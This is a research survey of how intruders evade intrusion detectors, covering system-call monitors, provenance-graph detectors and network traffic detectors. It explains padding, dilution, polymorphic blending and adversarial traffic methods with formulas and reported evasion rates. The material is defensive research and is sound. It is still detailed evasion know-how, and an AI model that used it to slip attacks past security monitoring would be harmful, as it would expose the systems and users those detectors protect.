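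Even a detector that checks nearly every system-call argument can miss an attack. *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) considers detectors that check every argument except the data a program reads and writes. The intruder lets the program run normally and alters only that data as it enters or leaves. The program still makes its usual calls, in their usual order and from their usual places, so the intruder needs no no-ops. On an Apache web server, such an attack could steal financial information or impersonate a website, but it could not give the intruder a command shell with full privileges. The detector therefore gave the rest of the machine some protection but left the server's users exposed.

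### Signs of the break-in

All these attacks begin after the intruder has taken control. Wagner and Soto assumed that an intruder could get that far without making any unusual system calls, but the exploit they chose made some. Of the 86 calls that the argument detector flagged, 84 came from the exploit repeatedly probing the server to find settings that worked. An attacker who knew the settings beforehand could skip most of the probing, but would still need at least one of those calls.

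In real exploits against four Linux programs, the entry phase, before the intruder's first command ran, produced 8 percent of the attack's total mismatches under stide for traceroute, 31 percent for restore, 32 percent for the file-sharing server Samba and 73 percent for wu-ftpd. Even if everything after the entry phase had matched the baseline perfectly, 3 to 25 percent of the windows would still have been unfamiliar, depending on the attack.

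An attacker can reduce this percentage by adding normal-looking calls after the break-in, but the mismatches from the entry phase remain. They are a particular problem for the attacker under pH, which in these tests delayed each call by $0.01 \times 2^k$ seconds for $k$ recent anomalies. With 30 anomalies, each call takes about 124 days, so the program stalls before the disguised part of the attack can do much. An automated search found the least anomalous version of each attack, but the delays still lasted days.

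An attacker must therefore break in without appearing anomalous, as well as disguise the sequence of system calls. If one vulnerability doesn't allow this, the attacker may have to find another. The tests probably exaggerate this difficulty, because the detectors had learned from only five to ten ordinary uses of each program, so many things would look anomalous to them. The tests also did not measure how often harmless activity would have triggered the same delays.

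### Keeping part of the record secret

An attacker who plans a disguised sequence in advance has to know what the detector will record. In *Syscalls Obfuscation for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks*, Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi made the record harder to predict by adding their own no-ops. Their module runs inside the operating system and repeats selected system calls a secret number of times. The repeats have no effect, but the detector records them and learns them as part of the baseline.

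Suppose a program calls "open", "read" and "write", and the module repeats the first call once, the second twice and the third once. The detector learns the sequence "open, open, read, read, read, write, write". The module repeats only calls that come from the program's own code, so if injected code calls "open, read, write", the record contains just those three calls, which do not match the baseline. The secret repeat counts work somewhat like a cryptographic key, because the defender can publish the method without revealing them. If each machine has its own counts, an attacker also gains less from studying the baseline of a similar machine.

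Bruschi and colleagues ran Wagner and Soto's attack on a file-transfer server protected by a sequence detector. The attack succeeded only when the module was off. The module slowed a web server by only 0.07 percent, but they tested this on just one small website. They acknowledged that the module would not stop an attack like that of Kruegel and colleagues in 2005, in which the program's own code makes the calls. The module then adds the expected repeats, and the detector finds nothing wrong.

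### The price of precision

Every extra check has a cost in false alarms, which Inoue and Somayaji's sets make easier to see. As before, $B$ is the set of states the detector treats as safe and $S$ the set of states that really are. Suppose a designer adds a check to an existing detector, trains it on the same data, and calls the new accepted set $B'$. Anything that passes the new detector must also have passed the old one, so $B' \subseteq B$. It follows that

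$$B' \setminus S \subseteq B \setminus S \quad \text{and} \quad S \setminus B' \supseteq S \setminus B$$

Recording more about each system call cannot enlarge the room for mimicry (left) or shrink the set of safe states that cause false alarms (right). More training can then make the detector accept some of those safe states again.

Inoue and Somayaji compared how much training different detectors need by counting the different observations each one could make. If a program can use $c$ different system calls, Forrest's pairs with a window of $w$ allow about $wc^2$ observations. Sekar's detector allows $ac$, where $a$ is the number of places in the program that make a system call. A detector that records the whole call stack allows about $cn^h$, where $n$ is the number of places that call a function leading to a system call, and $h$ is the greatest depth of the stack. With 200 system calls,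 a window of six and 1,000 places that make system calls, Forrest's pairs allow about 240,000 observations and Sekar's detector allows 200,000. With $n = 100$ and a depth of five, the call-stack detector allows about two trillion. A program will use only a tiny fraction of these, but the detector has to learn which ones.

One way to avoid the extra training is to derive the model from the program's code, as Wagner and Dean did in 2001. Such a model includes every path the program can take, so it should raise virtually no false alarms. But if it records the same information as a learned baseline, it accepts everything the baseline accepts, and more. Inoue and Somayaji concluded that later code-based detectors resisted mimicry because they recorded more information, not because their models were derived without learning.

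Code-based detectors also cannot recognise an attack that stays within the program's own code. Inoue and Somayaji thought such a detector could reasonably have caught only one attack from Forrest's 1996 experiments, a buffer overrun. A learned baseline can catch some of the others because it also reflects which parts of the program people normally use. In one test, Somayaji and Forrest's detector detected someone using a backdoor in a remote-login program, even though the backdoor's code had been there during training.

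The theoretical case that added precision raises false alarms is stronger than the practical evidence. Inoue and Somayaji found that false-positive rates seemed to rise roughly with the number of possible observations, but said the published data made this hard to determine. Gao and colleagues assumed that their detectors had enough training and did not measure false alarms. Mutz and colleagues' argument detector raised fewer false alarms than Forrest's method and also missed fewer attacks. This does not contradict the theory, because their detector replaced one kind of information with another instead of adding to it.

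Running both detectors together, as Mutz and colleagues suggested, would bring back the high number of false alarms. If an alarm from either one counts, the pair would have caught all 25 attacks in the Lincoln Laboratory recordings, but with between 208 and 247 false alarms, depending on how many the two had in common. The argument detector alone caught all 25 with 39 false alarms, so the other detector would have added only false alarms on those recordings. It would help against an attacker who imitates normal arguments, but the recordings did not test that.

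Inoue and Somayaji preferred to combine several simple detectors that record different things, each tuned to raise few false alarms even if it misses more attacks. They had not tested such a combination, and they wrote in 2006 that researchers still knew relatively little about how even the simpler detectors performed in everyday use.

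## Are detectors that model a machine's whole history harder to fool?

Detectors such as stide and pH track each program separately and keep only its last few system calls. A newer family of detectors uses a provenance graph, a record of the whole machine that links each event to the events that led to it. The graph's nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are the events that connect them, such as a process reading a file.

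DARPA, the research agency of the US military, recorded many such graphs in its Transparent Computing programme, in which professional testers attacked a small network. In one attack, a user's Firefox browser connected to a malicious advertising server, which used a flaw in the browser to place the attacker's code in its memory. This code created a file and ran it as a new process with full privileges, and the new process connected to the attacker's server. In simplified form, the graph contains this chain:

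advertising server → Firefox → new file → new process → attacker's server

Browsers often connect to servers, create files and start processes, so an attack that does these things through a browser looks ordinary at each step. In a list of system calls, an intruder can separate the steps with no-ops until no window the detector examines contains two of them. In a provenance graph, the steps stay connected however much happens between them, because new edges do not remove existing ones. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer therefore wrote in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) that analysing these graphs "fundamentally strengthens detection robustness".

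### From a graph to a list of numbers

A busy machine produces millions of edges, and no two days produce the same graph, so detectors compare simplified versions. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, described the usual procedure as three functions applied in turn. The detector raises an alarm for a graph $G$ if

$$F(E(N(G))) \ge \alpha$$

Here $N$ breaks the graph into small pieces, and $E$ encodes them as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. $F$ measures how far this vector is from the nearest one learned from harmless activity, and $\alpha$ is the threshold.

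Each stage of processing discards information. StreamSpot and Unicorn break a graph into pieces, each containing a node and its surroundings up to a fixed number of steps away (one for StreamSpot and three for Unicorn in the tests by Goyal and colleagues). ProvDetector uses paths of at most ten steps. If an intruder's process visits a news site more than three steps from the break-in, Unicorn produces the same piece as it would for an innocent user's visit. The chain of causes that was supposed to defeat mimicry is still in the graph, but no single piece contains all of it. StreamSpot also replaces names with types, so a password file and a holiday photo both become "file".

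The encoding loses more information. StreamSpot adds up numerical codes for all the pieces and keeps only the sign of each total. Unicorn records the proportion of pieces of each kind. ProvDetector keeps only the 20 most unusual paths. The comparison then reduces the vector to a distance, so a few very strange pieces can give the same result as many slightly unusual ones.

### Diluting an attack

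An intruder can exploit these losses by surrounding the attack with copies of harmless activity. The simplest case is a detector that averages the vectors of all the pieces. Suppose the attack consists of $m$ pieces with average $a$, normal activity has average $b$, and the intruder adds $k$ harmless pieces that also average $b$. If the additions leave the attack's own pieces unchanged, the new average is

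$$v = \frac{m\,a + k\,b}{m + k}$$

and its distance from normal is

$$\lVert v - b \rVert = \frac{m}{m+k}\,\lVert a - b \rVert$$

If an attack of 100 pieces starts at five times the threshold distance, adding 400 harmless pieces brings it down to the threshold, and adding more takes it below. The intruder can make the distance as small as necessary this way, without removing or changing any part of the attack. A stricter threshold requires more padding but also causes more false alarms.

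Padding meant to fool a whole-history detector mainly has to be plentiful and in the right proportions, whereas Wagner and Soto's no-ops had to fit between particular calls in a particular order. Diluting an attack with ordinary activity does not work on ProvDetector, which compares only the 20 most unusual paths with its training data. But an intruder can fill those 20 places with harmless paths that are even more unusual than the attack and also occurred in the training data, so the detector never examines the attack.

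### The tests of 2023

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors. They ran the published code of StreamSpot and Unicorn, rebuilt ProvDetector and a detector called Pagoda after corresponding with their designers, and wrote the fifth themselves. It was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress graphs and reconstruct them. All five detected the original attacks and missed the padded versions every time. For three of them, the tests covered both a set of browsing recordings and the DARPA recording of the Firefox attack:

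| Detector | Edges added to browsing attack | Edges added to DARPA attack |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Adding 40,000 edges in the same proportions as normal activity was also enough to fool StreamSpot on the browsing recordings. A harmless browsing graph had about 295,000 edges, while an unpadded attack graph had only 28,000. Even the heaviest padding brought the attack only to roughly the size of normal activity, so counting events would not have exposed it. On the busier DARPA machine, 80,000 edges amounted to less than 2 percent of normal activity.

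The 100 percent success rate covers more than 100 attack graphs but only two different attacks. One is a browser attack, whose repeated runs produced 100 of the graphs, and the other is the DARPA attack. The result is still strong evidence of a design flaw, because the same principle worked on detectors with different encodings and the calculation above explains why.

Running several detectors together did not prevent evasion. Padding designed for ProvDetector failed against StreamSpot and Unicorn, but Goyal and colleagues evaded all three at once by combining two kinds of padding. Changing a detector's settings without the attacker's knowledge helped little. Under 14 of the 15 settings they tried, the detectors still missed every padded attack. The exception was ProvDetector with paths of up to 20 steps, which missed 86 percent.

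They also attacked a live virtual machine, which Wagner and Soto had not done. An intruder who could read the machine's logs copied its normal browsing and evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector. An intruder without access to the logs visited other popular websites instead, and none of the three detectors raised an alarm, although some of these visits appeared among ProvDetector's 20 most unusual paths.

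Most experiments assume that the intruder has already broken in and can read or infer what the logs contain. The intruder can only add events connected to the attack's own processes, and the operating system, logging software and detector all remain intact. The intruder does not need to know the threshold, since extra padding can make up for a wrong guess. However, each kind of padding is designed for a particular way of encoding graphs.

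For comparison, Goyal and colleagues tried RL-S2V, a general-purpose program that learns by trial and error which edges to add to a graph. After seven days of training in each of several configurations, it had not evaded StreamSpot once, while their own method took less than two seconds per attempt. RL-S2V's designers had only used it to make a single change to a graph, and they told Goyal and colleagues that it was unlikely to succeed at this task. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well learning-based attacks work in general.

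Goyal and colleagues suggested two remedies. One was to stop judging whole graphs. The other was to build the root cause of each event into the detector, so that padding would stay linked to the break-in. Goyal, Wang and Bates later pursued this second idea in a detector called R-CAID, which *SoK* (2026), a review of time and evidence in host-based detection, lists among the defences against mimicry.

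### Judging one node or one event at a time

If a detector scores every node separately, harmless activity elsewhere in the graph should do little to hide a malicious process. Many recent detectors work this way, and others score single edges. Velox, a detector from *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), takes this approach furthest. The paper benchmarked eight existing detectors, rebuilt in a common framework, and found that a simple neural network matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets.

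*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) explains that Velox receives the names of the two things an edge connects, such as a program's command line and a file path, and predicts what kind of event joins them. The worse the prediction, the higher the anomaly score. Padding cannot dilute this score, because no other edge enters the calculation. But Velox therefore ignores nearly all of the history that provenance graphs were meant to preserve, so its resistance to dilution is not evidence that modelling a machine's whole history makes a detector harder to fool.

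An attacker facing such a detector has to change the suspicious events themselves. ProvNinja, a tool that Mukherjee and colleagues presented in 2023, looks for the conspicuous events in an attack and replaces them with sequences of common events that serve the same purpose. This takes more care than padding, because a bad replacement can break the attack. Detectors that score edges can also miss unmodified attacks. Yang, Xu and colleagues found in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) that some attack events received low scores because events of that type were common in harmless activity.

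Detectors that score nodes have the opposite weakness and often flag harmless things just because they are new. In the same tests, MAGIC and NodLink, two such detectors, each raised more than 90,000 false alarms on one DARPA recording. Yang and colleagues combined both approaches in a detector called ProvFusion. They also reproduced the 2023 attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added edges. Detection became modestly less accurate, but the attack could still be detected, and they concluded that detectors at the level of nodes and edges remain resilient. However, they added fewer edges than Goyal and colleagues, who had used between 10,000 and 80,000 to evade detectors on DARPA data.

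Two other detectors did well in similar tests. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on copies of harmless graphs with some nodes and edges added, removed or swapped. The network learned to give these copies nearly the same vectors as the originals, so that an attacker's alterations would also have little effect. To test the detector, they altered 10, 20 or 50 percent of the nodes or edges in the graphs, either during detection or in the training data.

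Sang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious nodes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. MirGuard's score fell from 0.989 without an attack to 0.872 in the worst case, when the alterations were split evenly between the graph's structure and its nodes' features. In the same test, the older detectors FLASH, MAGIC and Threatrace scored 0.777, 0.655 and 0.489. MirGuard's probability of ranking a random malicious node above a random harmless one never fell below 0.96.

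*ProvAgent* (2026) ran the attack code released by Goyal and colleagues on a DARPA recording and reported stable detection. The system learns each program's range of behaviour, so harmless activity copied from elsewhere can make a hijacked program look more suspicious. This is a plausible defence against indiscriminate padding, but it would be less effective if the attacker copied only behaviour that was normal for the hijacked program.

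### Surviving an old attack and surviving a new one

All three tests used attacks that earlier researchers had designed for other detectors, or variations on those attacks. The tests therefore show whether a detector would withstand an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who knows the detector can look for whatever changes work best against it.

Let $s(G)$ be the detector's anomaly score for an attack $G$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all changes that would leave the attack working. A fixed test picks one change $T_0$ in advance and measures $s(T_0(G))$. An adaptive test searches for the change that lowers the score most. Since $T_0$ is only one of the possible changes,

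$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} s(T(G)) \le s(T_0(G))$$

The fixed test can prove that a detector is vulnerable, but a detector that passes may still be vulnerable to a different change. For pH, Wagner and Soto could search every trace that fitted their description of an attack, so an unsuccessful search proved that no such trace could evade the detector. Nobody has an equivalent search for neural networks on large graphs. Even an adaptive test may miss an attack because its search is poor, as RL-S2V's was against StreamSpot.

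None of the three robustness tests was adaptive. Yang and colleagues reproduced the 2023 attack, the ProvAgent test used that attack's released code, and Sang and colleagues altered fixed proportions of each graph without checking which alterations worked best against MirGuard. MirGuard's test was also easier because its training had included the same general kinds of alteration. Sang and colleagues argued that large alterations would be hard to make unnoticed in practice. That is reasonable for changes to half a graph, but a better-chosen attack might not need to change so much.

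### An attack fitted to the detector

In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) adaptively tested four detectors that score nodes: FLASH, MAGIC, NodLink and Threatrace. For each malicious node, their attack, Contorter, uses the detector's own vectors to find a harmless node of the same type with a similar vector, then pads the malicious node with similar connections. If the detector still flags the malicious node, the attacker imitates another node that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

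The main protection of node-level scoring is that padding elsewhere in the graph hardly affects a malicious node's score. But these detectors judge a node at least partly by its connections, so an intruder who controls a process can get around this protection by adding connections to that process.

Recall, the share of malicious nodes that a detector catches, fell by 59 percentage points on average, from about 80 percent to 21 percent. The average hides a large difference between two groups of DARPA recordings, E3 from the Transparent Computing programme and the later OpTC:

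| Detector | Recall on E3, before and after | Recall on OpTC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FLASH | 93% → 7% | 29% → 18% |
| MAGIC | 99% → 2% | 75% → 61% |
| NodLink | 83% → 11% | 66% → 3% |
| Threatrace | 98% → 12% | 78% → 72% |

Nasr and colleagues attributed the attack's weaker results on OpTC partly to the dataset's richer information about each event and partly to its having fewer and less varied harmless nodes to imitate. But the detectors that still caught the attack on OpTC were already working poorly. FLASH caught fewer than a third of the malicious nodes before the attack. During the attack, Threatrace flagged 63 percent of harmless nodes and MAGIC 44 percent, and a detector that flags most things will also flag most attacks. Only NodLink had worked reasonably well on OpTC, with few false alarms, and Contorter hid nearly all the malicious activity from it.

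A fixed test can make a detector look robust when a different attack would defeat it, as a comparison on FLASH shows. FLASH's own published robustness test connects malicious nodes to randomly chosen harmless ones. Across eight sets of recordings, this older kind of attack raised FLASH's average recall from 72 to 85 percent, because the random connections made the malicious nodes look stranger. On the same recordings, Contorter lowered average recall to 8 percent with about a sixth as many added edges.

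The older approach also became more effective when Nasr and colleagues made a small correction, updating each node's description to reflect its new connections. Average recall fell to 43 percent, and FLASH missed every malicious node in two of the recordings. They tried to include ProvNinja as well, but its published code was incomplete. Their own simplified version did not reduce recall, which is weak evidence about the original tool.

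Contorter's main results are for a very well-informed attacker. As in the 2023 attack, the intruder can read or infer the logs, and the operating system and logging software remain intact. The intruder also knows the detector's design and can test each change on the detector or on a copy trained on similar data. An attacker who doesn't know the detector and can't test changes has to choose padding using only node type and number of connections. In that case, average recall fell by about 38 percentage points, to 41 percent, but the results were erratic. On one recording, FLASH still caught every malicious node, while MAGIC and Threatrace caught none.

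Most of these experiments edited recorded graphs. To test whether the additions were realistic, Nasr and colleagues tried to perform them on a real Windows machine, using padding chosen from someone else's recordings. About 81 percent worked, and most of the rest failed because they referred to files that were not on the machine or to network addresses that no longer responded. Nasr and colleagues did not report whether a detector on that machine would then have missed the attack, so Contorter has less support from live tests than the 2023 method.

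The recall figures also depend on which nodes count as malicious. The labels that Nasr and colleagues used for three of the E3 recordings mark between about 13,000 and 68,000 nodes as malicious. Bilot and Pasquier checked DARPA recordings by hand and found only 41 to 123 nodes per dataset that belonged to the attacks. Earlier researchers had often labelled everything near an attack or descended from it as malicious. If recall falls on such labels, most of the nodes that the detector no longer flags may therefore be harmless.

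An administrator may also need only one correct alarm to discover an intrusion. With about 13,000 labelled nodes, a detector whose recall rounds to zero could still have detected as many as 64, and some of those might reveal the intrusion. With FLASH, the administrator would have to find them among roughly 3,000 false alarms.

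## Can malicious network traffic be made to fit a learned traffic profile?

Unlike a host-based detector, a network-based detector can examine an attack before it reaches the machine. Network traffic consists of packets, small blocks of data that computers send to each other, and an attacker chooses almost everything in the packets that carry an attack.

### A profile of byte frequencies

*Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) introduced PAYL, a detector that examines the content of packets rather than their addresses. Each byte has one of 256 possible values. Ordinary web requests consist mostly of the values that represent printable characters, while the machine code in an attack uses many others.

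PAYL ignores the order of the bytes and records only how often each value occurs. From normal traffic, it learns each value's average share of a packet, $\mu_i$, and the standard deviation of that share, $\sigma_i$, which measures how much it varies between packets. It keeps separate profiles for different services, packet lengths and directions of travel. A new packet in which value $i$ has the share $x_i$ gets the score

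$$d = \sum_{i=0}^{255} \frac{|x_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i + s}$$

where $s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the letter "e" normally makes up 4 percent of a packet with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a packet with 7 percent adds about 3 to the score. PAYL raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold.

In traffic that Lincoln Laboratory recorded in 1999, PAYL detected 57 of 97 attacks with a false-positive rate below 1 percent for each service. On web traffic, its accuracy was nearly 100 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Wang and Stolfo argued that PAYL resisted mimicry because an attacker would not know the target's normal frequencies, and would have to eavesdrop for a long time and then work out how to pad the attack. They designed PAYL to keep learning and gradually discard old traffic, which also gives an attacker a chance to poison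 its profile.

### Padding a message to match

A polymorphic attack encodes itself differently each time so that no single signature matches every version, but the versions still don't look like normal traffic. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) described how an attacker could choose the encoding and add padding so that each version also matched the detector's profile.

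Suppose that normal messages use only three symbols: 50 percent a, 30 percent b and 20 percent c. A hostile message has eight symbols, of which four are c. The attacker adds symbols that the recipient will ignore:

| Symbol | Normal share | In the message | Padding | Total | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 2 | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| b | 30% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| c | 20% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20% |

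The frequencies now match exactly, and the original eight symbols are still there in the same order, but the message has grown to 20 symbols. The attacker can use less padding by first swapping a and c throughout the message, so that its most common symbol is also the most common one in normal traffic. The message then has four a, two b and two c, and needs only one more a and one more b. A short decoder sent with the message swaps the symbols back and discards the padding, so the message still does the same harm.

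In general, let $L$ be the length of the message after any swapping, $m_i$ the share of symbol $i$ in it, and $f_i$ the share of that symbol in normal traffic. The shortest message that matches the profile exactly has length

$$L' = L \cdot \max_i \frac{m_i}{f_i}$$

The most overused symbol determines the padded length, because padding can lower a symbol's share of the traffic but can't remove any occurrences of it. In the example, the padded length is $8 \times 2.5 = 20$ without the swap and $8 \times 1.25 = 10$ with it.

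Real attacks are more constrained because the decoder, its substitution table and the bytes that exploit the vulnerability must be sent unencoded, and they also count towards the byte frequencies. Fogla and colleagues adjusted the profile to account for these bytes and split the attack across several packets to make more room for padding.

They tested this on 15 days of web traffic to their department at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They trained PAYL on 14 days of it, about 4.4 million packets, and let the attacker learn from the remaining day. The attack exploited a known flaw in Windows Media Services. When they disguised it with CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but does not swap bytes, PAYL could detect every version. In packets of 1,460 bytes, those versions scored at least 355. A blended version in three such packets scored below 82, the threshold at which PAYL would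 flag 1 percent of normal packets.

The number of packets the attacker needed depended on their length and on how many false alarms the defender would accept. Fogla and colleagues also tested a version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes:

| What PAYL counts | Packet length (bytes) | Packets needed at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 418 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
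| Single bytes | 730 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Single bytes | 1,460 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pairs of bytes | 418 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Pairs of bytes | 730 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs of bytes | 1,460 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A stricter threshold made the attack longer but did not stop it, even when PAYL flagged one normal packet in ten. Counting pairs of bytes helped only marginally, because it raised the scores of both attacks and normal packets, so the threshold had to rise as well.

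The attacker's copy of the profile stabilized after only 8 to 40 packets of the chosen length, which is evidence against the claim that an attacker would have to eavesdrop for a long time. However, this attacker knew PAYL's algorithm and could observe traffic to the same network, and the experiment covered only one exploit at one site.

### A hard problem with easy approximations

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, asked whether a program could find the best blend for any detector of this kind. Like Wagner and Soto, they described the detector as a finite automaton, and they added probabilities where the detector counts frequencies. The attacker has to find an encoding key for which the automaton accepts both the key and the encoded attack.

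Wagner and Soto's search for disguised system calls was fast because the program had to track only the last few calls and the attacker's progress. An encoding key, however, applies to the whole message. If it turns a byte into "e" at the start, it must also turn that byte into "e" at the end, where "e" may not fit. Fogla and Lee proved that finding a key that fits everywhere is NP-complete, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves every case of such a problem. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into an attack. Each true-or-false variable becomes a byte with two possible encodings, and each condition becomes a stretch of the automaton that accepts only encodings that satisfy that condition.

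The result did not protect PAYL, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker needs only a blend that scores below the threshold, not the best one. Fogla and Lee used a commercial optimisation program to find keys for the single-byte version. It took 6.5 seconds on average and came within 0.2 percent of the best possible match. The simple rule from the earlier paper, which pairs common bytes with common bytes, had done almost as well. For the version that counts pairs of bytes, they started from a random key and improved it one step at a time, which took about ten minutes. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, two packets of 730 bytes were enough to evade the single-byte version and three to evade the byte-pair version.

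Fogla and Lee showed that it is also hard in general to determine whether any blending attack exists. A defender who searches with an approximate method and finds no blending attack has not proved that none exists, whereas Wagner and Soto's exhaustive search could provide such a proof.

### Anagram's longer sequences

PAYL's makers soon accepted that padding could defeat it. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram* (2006), described a successor that records which sequences of several successive bytes occur in normal traffic, without counting how often. It works much like stide, with bytes in place of system calls. If a packet contains $T$ sequences and $N$ of them are new, its score is

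$$\frac{N}{T}$$

Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of traffic to a web server at Columbia University and tested it on the next 72 hours. Using five-byte sequences, it detected all six attacks in the test and raised false alarms on about 0.006 percent of packets. With three-byte sequences, the false alarm rate was about 0.02 percent, because more of the sequences in the attacks also occurred in normal traffic. A rate of 0.01 percent meant about one false alarm an hour on this server.

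Wang and colleagues adapted a blending program supplied by Fogla and Lee's group to pad the attack with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of familiar sequences. Anagram still detected every version, because at least 15 to 20 percent of the sequences in each packet had to carry code and were new. The false-positive rate required to catch the attack was highest for the longest packets, at about 0.1 percent.

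The test did not include an attacker who also encodes the attack code itself in familiar sequences. This could work because Anagram, like stide, cannot detect an attack made up entirely of familiar sequences. Wang and colleagues expected it to be difficult, especially if the attacker did not know the sequence length.

### What a secret split protects

To make padding less reliable, Wang and colleagues used a secret pattern to divide each packet into parts. In one design, PAYL learned a separate model for each part, which stopped the blending attack but made the detector much slower. Anagram therefore keeps one model of normal traffic and applies the secret pattern only when testing a packet. The pattern randomly assigns stretches of at least ten bytes to one of two parts. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score.

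Suppose that 60 of a packet's 1,000 sequences are new, for a score of 6 percent. If the split puts 50 of them into a part with 400 sequences, that part scores 12.5 percent. Ignoring the few sequences that the split cuts through, the higher of the two scores can never be lower than the score for the whole packet:

$$\max\left(\frac{N_1}{T_1}, \frac{N_2}{T_2}\right) \ge \frac{N_1 + N_2}{T_1 + T_2}$$

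The same is true of harmless packets, so a higher threshold may offset some of the benefit. Over ten random patterns for each sequence length, the average false-positive rate was similar to the rate without a split, but some patterns did noticeably worse than others, particularly with short sequences. These tests measured the split's effect on false positives, but not how much harder it made an attacker's task.

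Because the split is secret, even an attacker who knows Anagram's algorithm and has a perfect copy of the normal traffic must guess where padding will dilute the hostile bytes. The split serves the same purpose as the secret repeat counts that Bruschi and colleagues added to system-call records. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not learn the split before breaking into the machine. After a break-in, the defender would have to choose a new one. An attacker who can see which test packets get through might be able to infer the split from outside, but Wang and colleagues did not examine this possibility. Hiding the split also achieves little if every part of an attack looks normal.

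Wang and colleagues did consider an extreme case in which each packet carries a single instruction and the rest of the packet is normal padding. To catch it, Anagram would need a threshold close to zero, and would flag 10 to 25 percent of all packets. They proposed sending the flagged requests to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server, which would answer them and check whether they did any harm. They estimated that if the copy were 20 percent slower, diverting 10 percent of requests would increase the average response time by 1 percent. Their formula gives 2 percent, which may still be acceptable.

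### Feature values that no traffic could have

Encryption hides the bytes that PAYL and Anagram examine. Many newer detectors instead analyze the sizes and timing of packets, often with a neural network. They describe a flow (the packets exchanged in one connection) by features such as average packet length or packets per second.

The easiest way to test such a detector is to alter the features directly and see whether its classification changes. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), for example, moves the features of attack flows towards those of normal traffic, then corrects impossible values such as negative byte counts. This avoids building an attack, but it doesn't prove that any real packets would have those features.

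*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which altered features can fail to describe a real attack. They may describe impossible traffic, such as a flow of ten packets totalling 2,000 bytes with an average of 350 bytes per packet instead of 200. Or they may describe traffic that is possible but harmless, such as a flood that arrives too slowly to overwhelm a server. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, argues that tests on features alone systematically overstate what an attacker can achieve, because changing a real packet to alter one feature also alters others.

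Counting invalid flows can greatly overstate how severe an attack is. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) applied seven standard methods for fooling neural networks to a common traffic dataset. Depending on the method, up to 80.3 percent of the altered flows were invalid. When they counted only valid flows, the measured severity of the attacks fell by 52 to 99.8 percent for most methods.

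The filter checked that the protocol, service and connection status were compatible but not that totals and averages agreed, so some of the flows that passed may still be impossible. However, the methods ignored the rules while altering the flows, and an attacker who accounted for those rules from the start could expect more of the flows to be valid.

An attack method designed to produce real packets can still lose its effect when the packets are saved. PANDA, a system by Swain and colleagues, turns a series of packets into an image, alters only the parts that represent the time between packets, and turns the image back into traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used PANDA against an anomaly detector trained only on harmless traffic from household devices. The altered images changed the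 detector's scores as intended. But after Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the traffic as ordinary packets and read it back in, the scores returned almost to those of the original attack. Saved packets must have timestamps in whole microseconds and in increasing order, and meeting these requirements undid much of the fine adjustment.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two additional detectors to recognise PANDA's alterations. One caught 99.7 percent of the altered samples, but it examined the images before they were converted into real packets. The other caught 98.6 percent of samples from the saved packets, which had already lost most of their disguise. Both detectors focus on timing, and both were tested on the assumption that the attacker did not know about them.

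### Attacks built from packets

Evasion rates are much higher for methods that work with packets from the start. The program by You and colleagues learns by trial and error how to change a flow one packet at a time. It keeps the original contents, adds padding and adjusts the timing, then recalculates the features from the packets, so totals and averages always agree. On average, 92.78 percent of the attacks that six detectors had originally caught went undetected after these changes. All six were classifiers trained on both attacks and harmless traffic, so the result does not directly show how well the method would work against a detector that learns only from normal traffic.

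You et al. calculated the features of these flows but did not attack a real target with them. They used the traffic rate as a sign of whether an attack would still work, and the rate often changed considerably. For password-guessing attacks that evaded one of the neural networks, it differed from the original by 76 percent on average. Slow guessing can still succeed, but it is a weaker attack. Methods also differ in how reliably they produce valid traffic. In the tests reported in *NetGuise* (2026), some successful evasions by earlier methods did not correspond to valid packet sequences. NetGuise builds the rules for valid packets into its traffic generator.

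The strongest result comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. Their system, NetMasquerade, learns normal patterns of packet size and timing from public traffic recordings, then alters an attack in at most ten steps. Training penalizes changes that would make the attack ineffective. NetMasquerade evaded six detectors in 80 scenarios with a success rate above 96.65 percent, although some of the detectors were supposed to resist earlier evasion methods.

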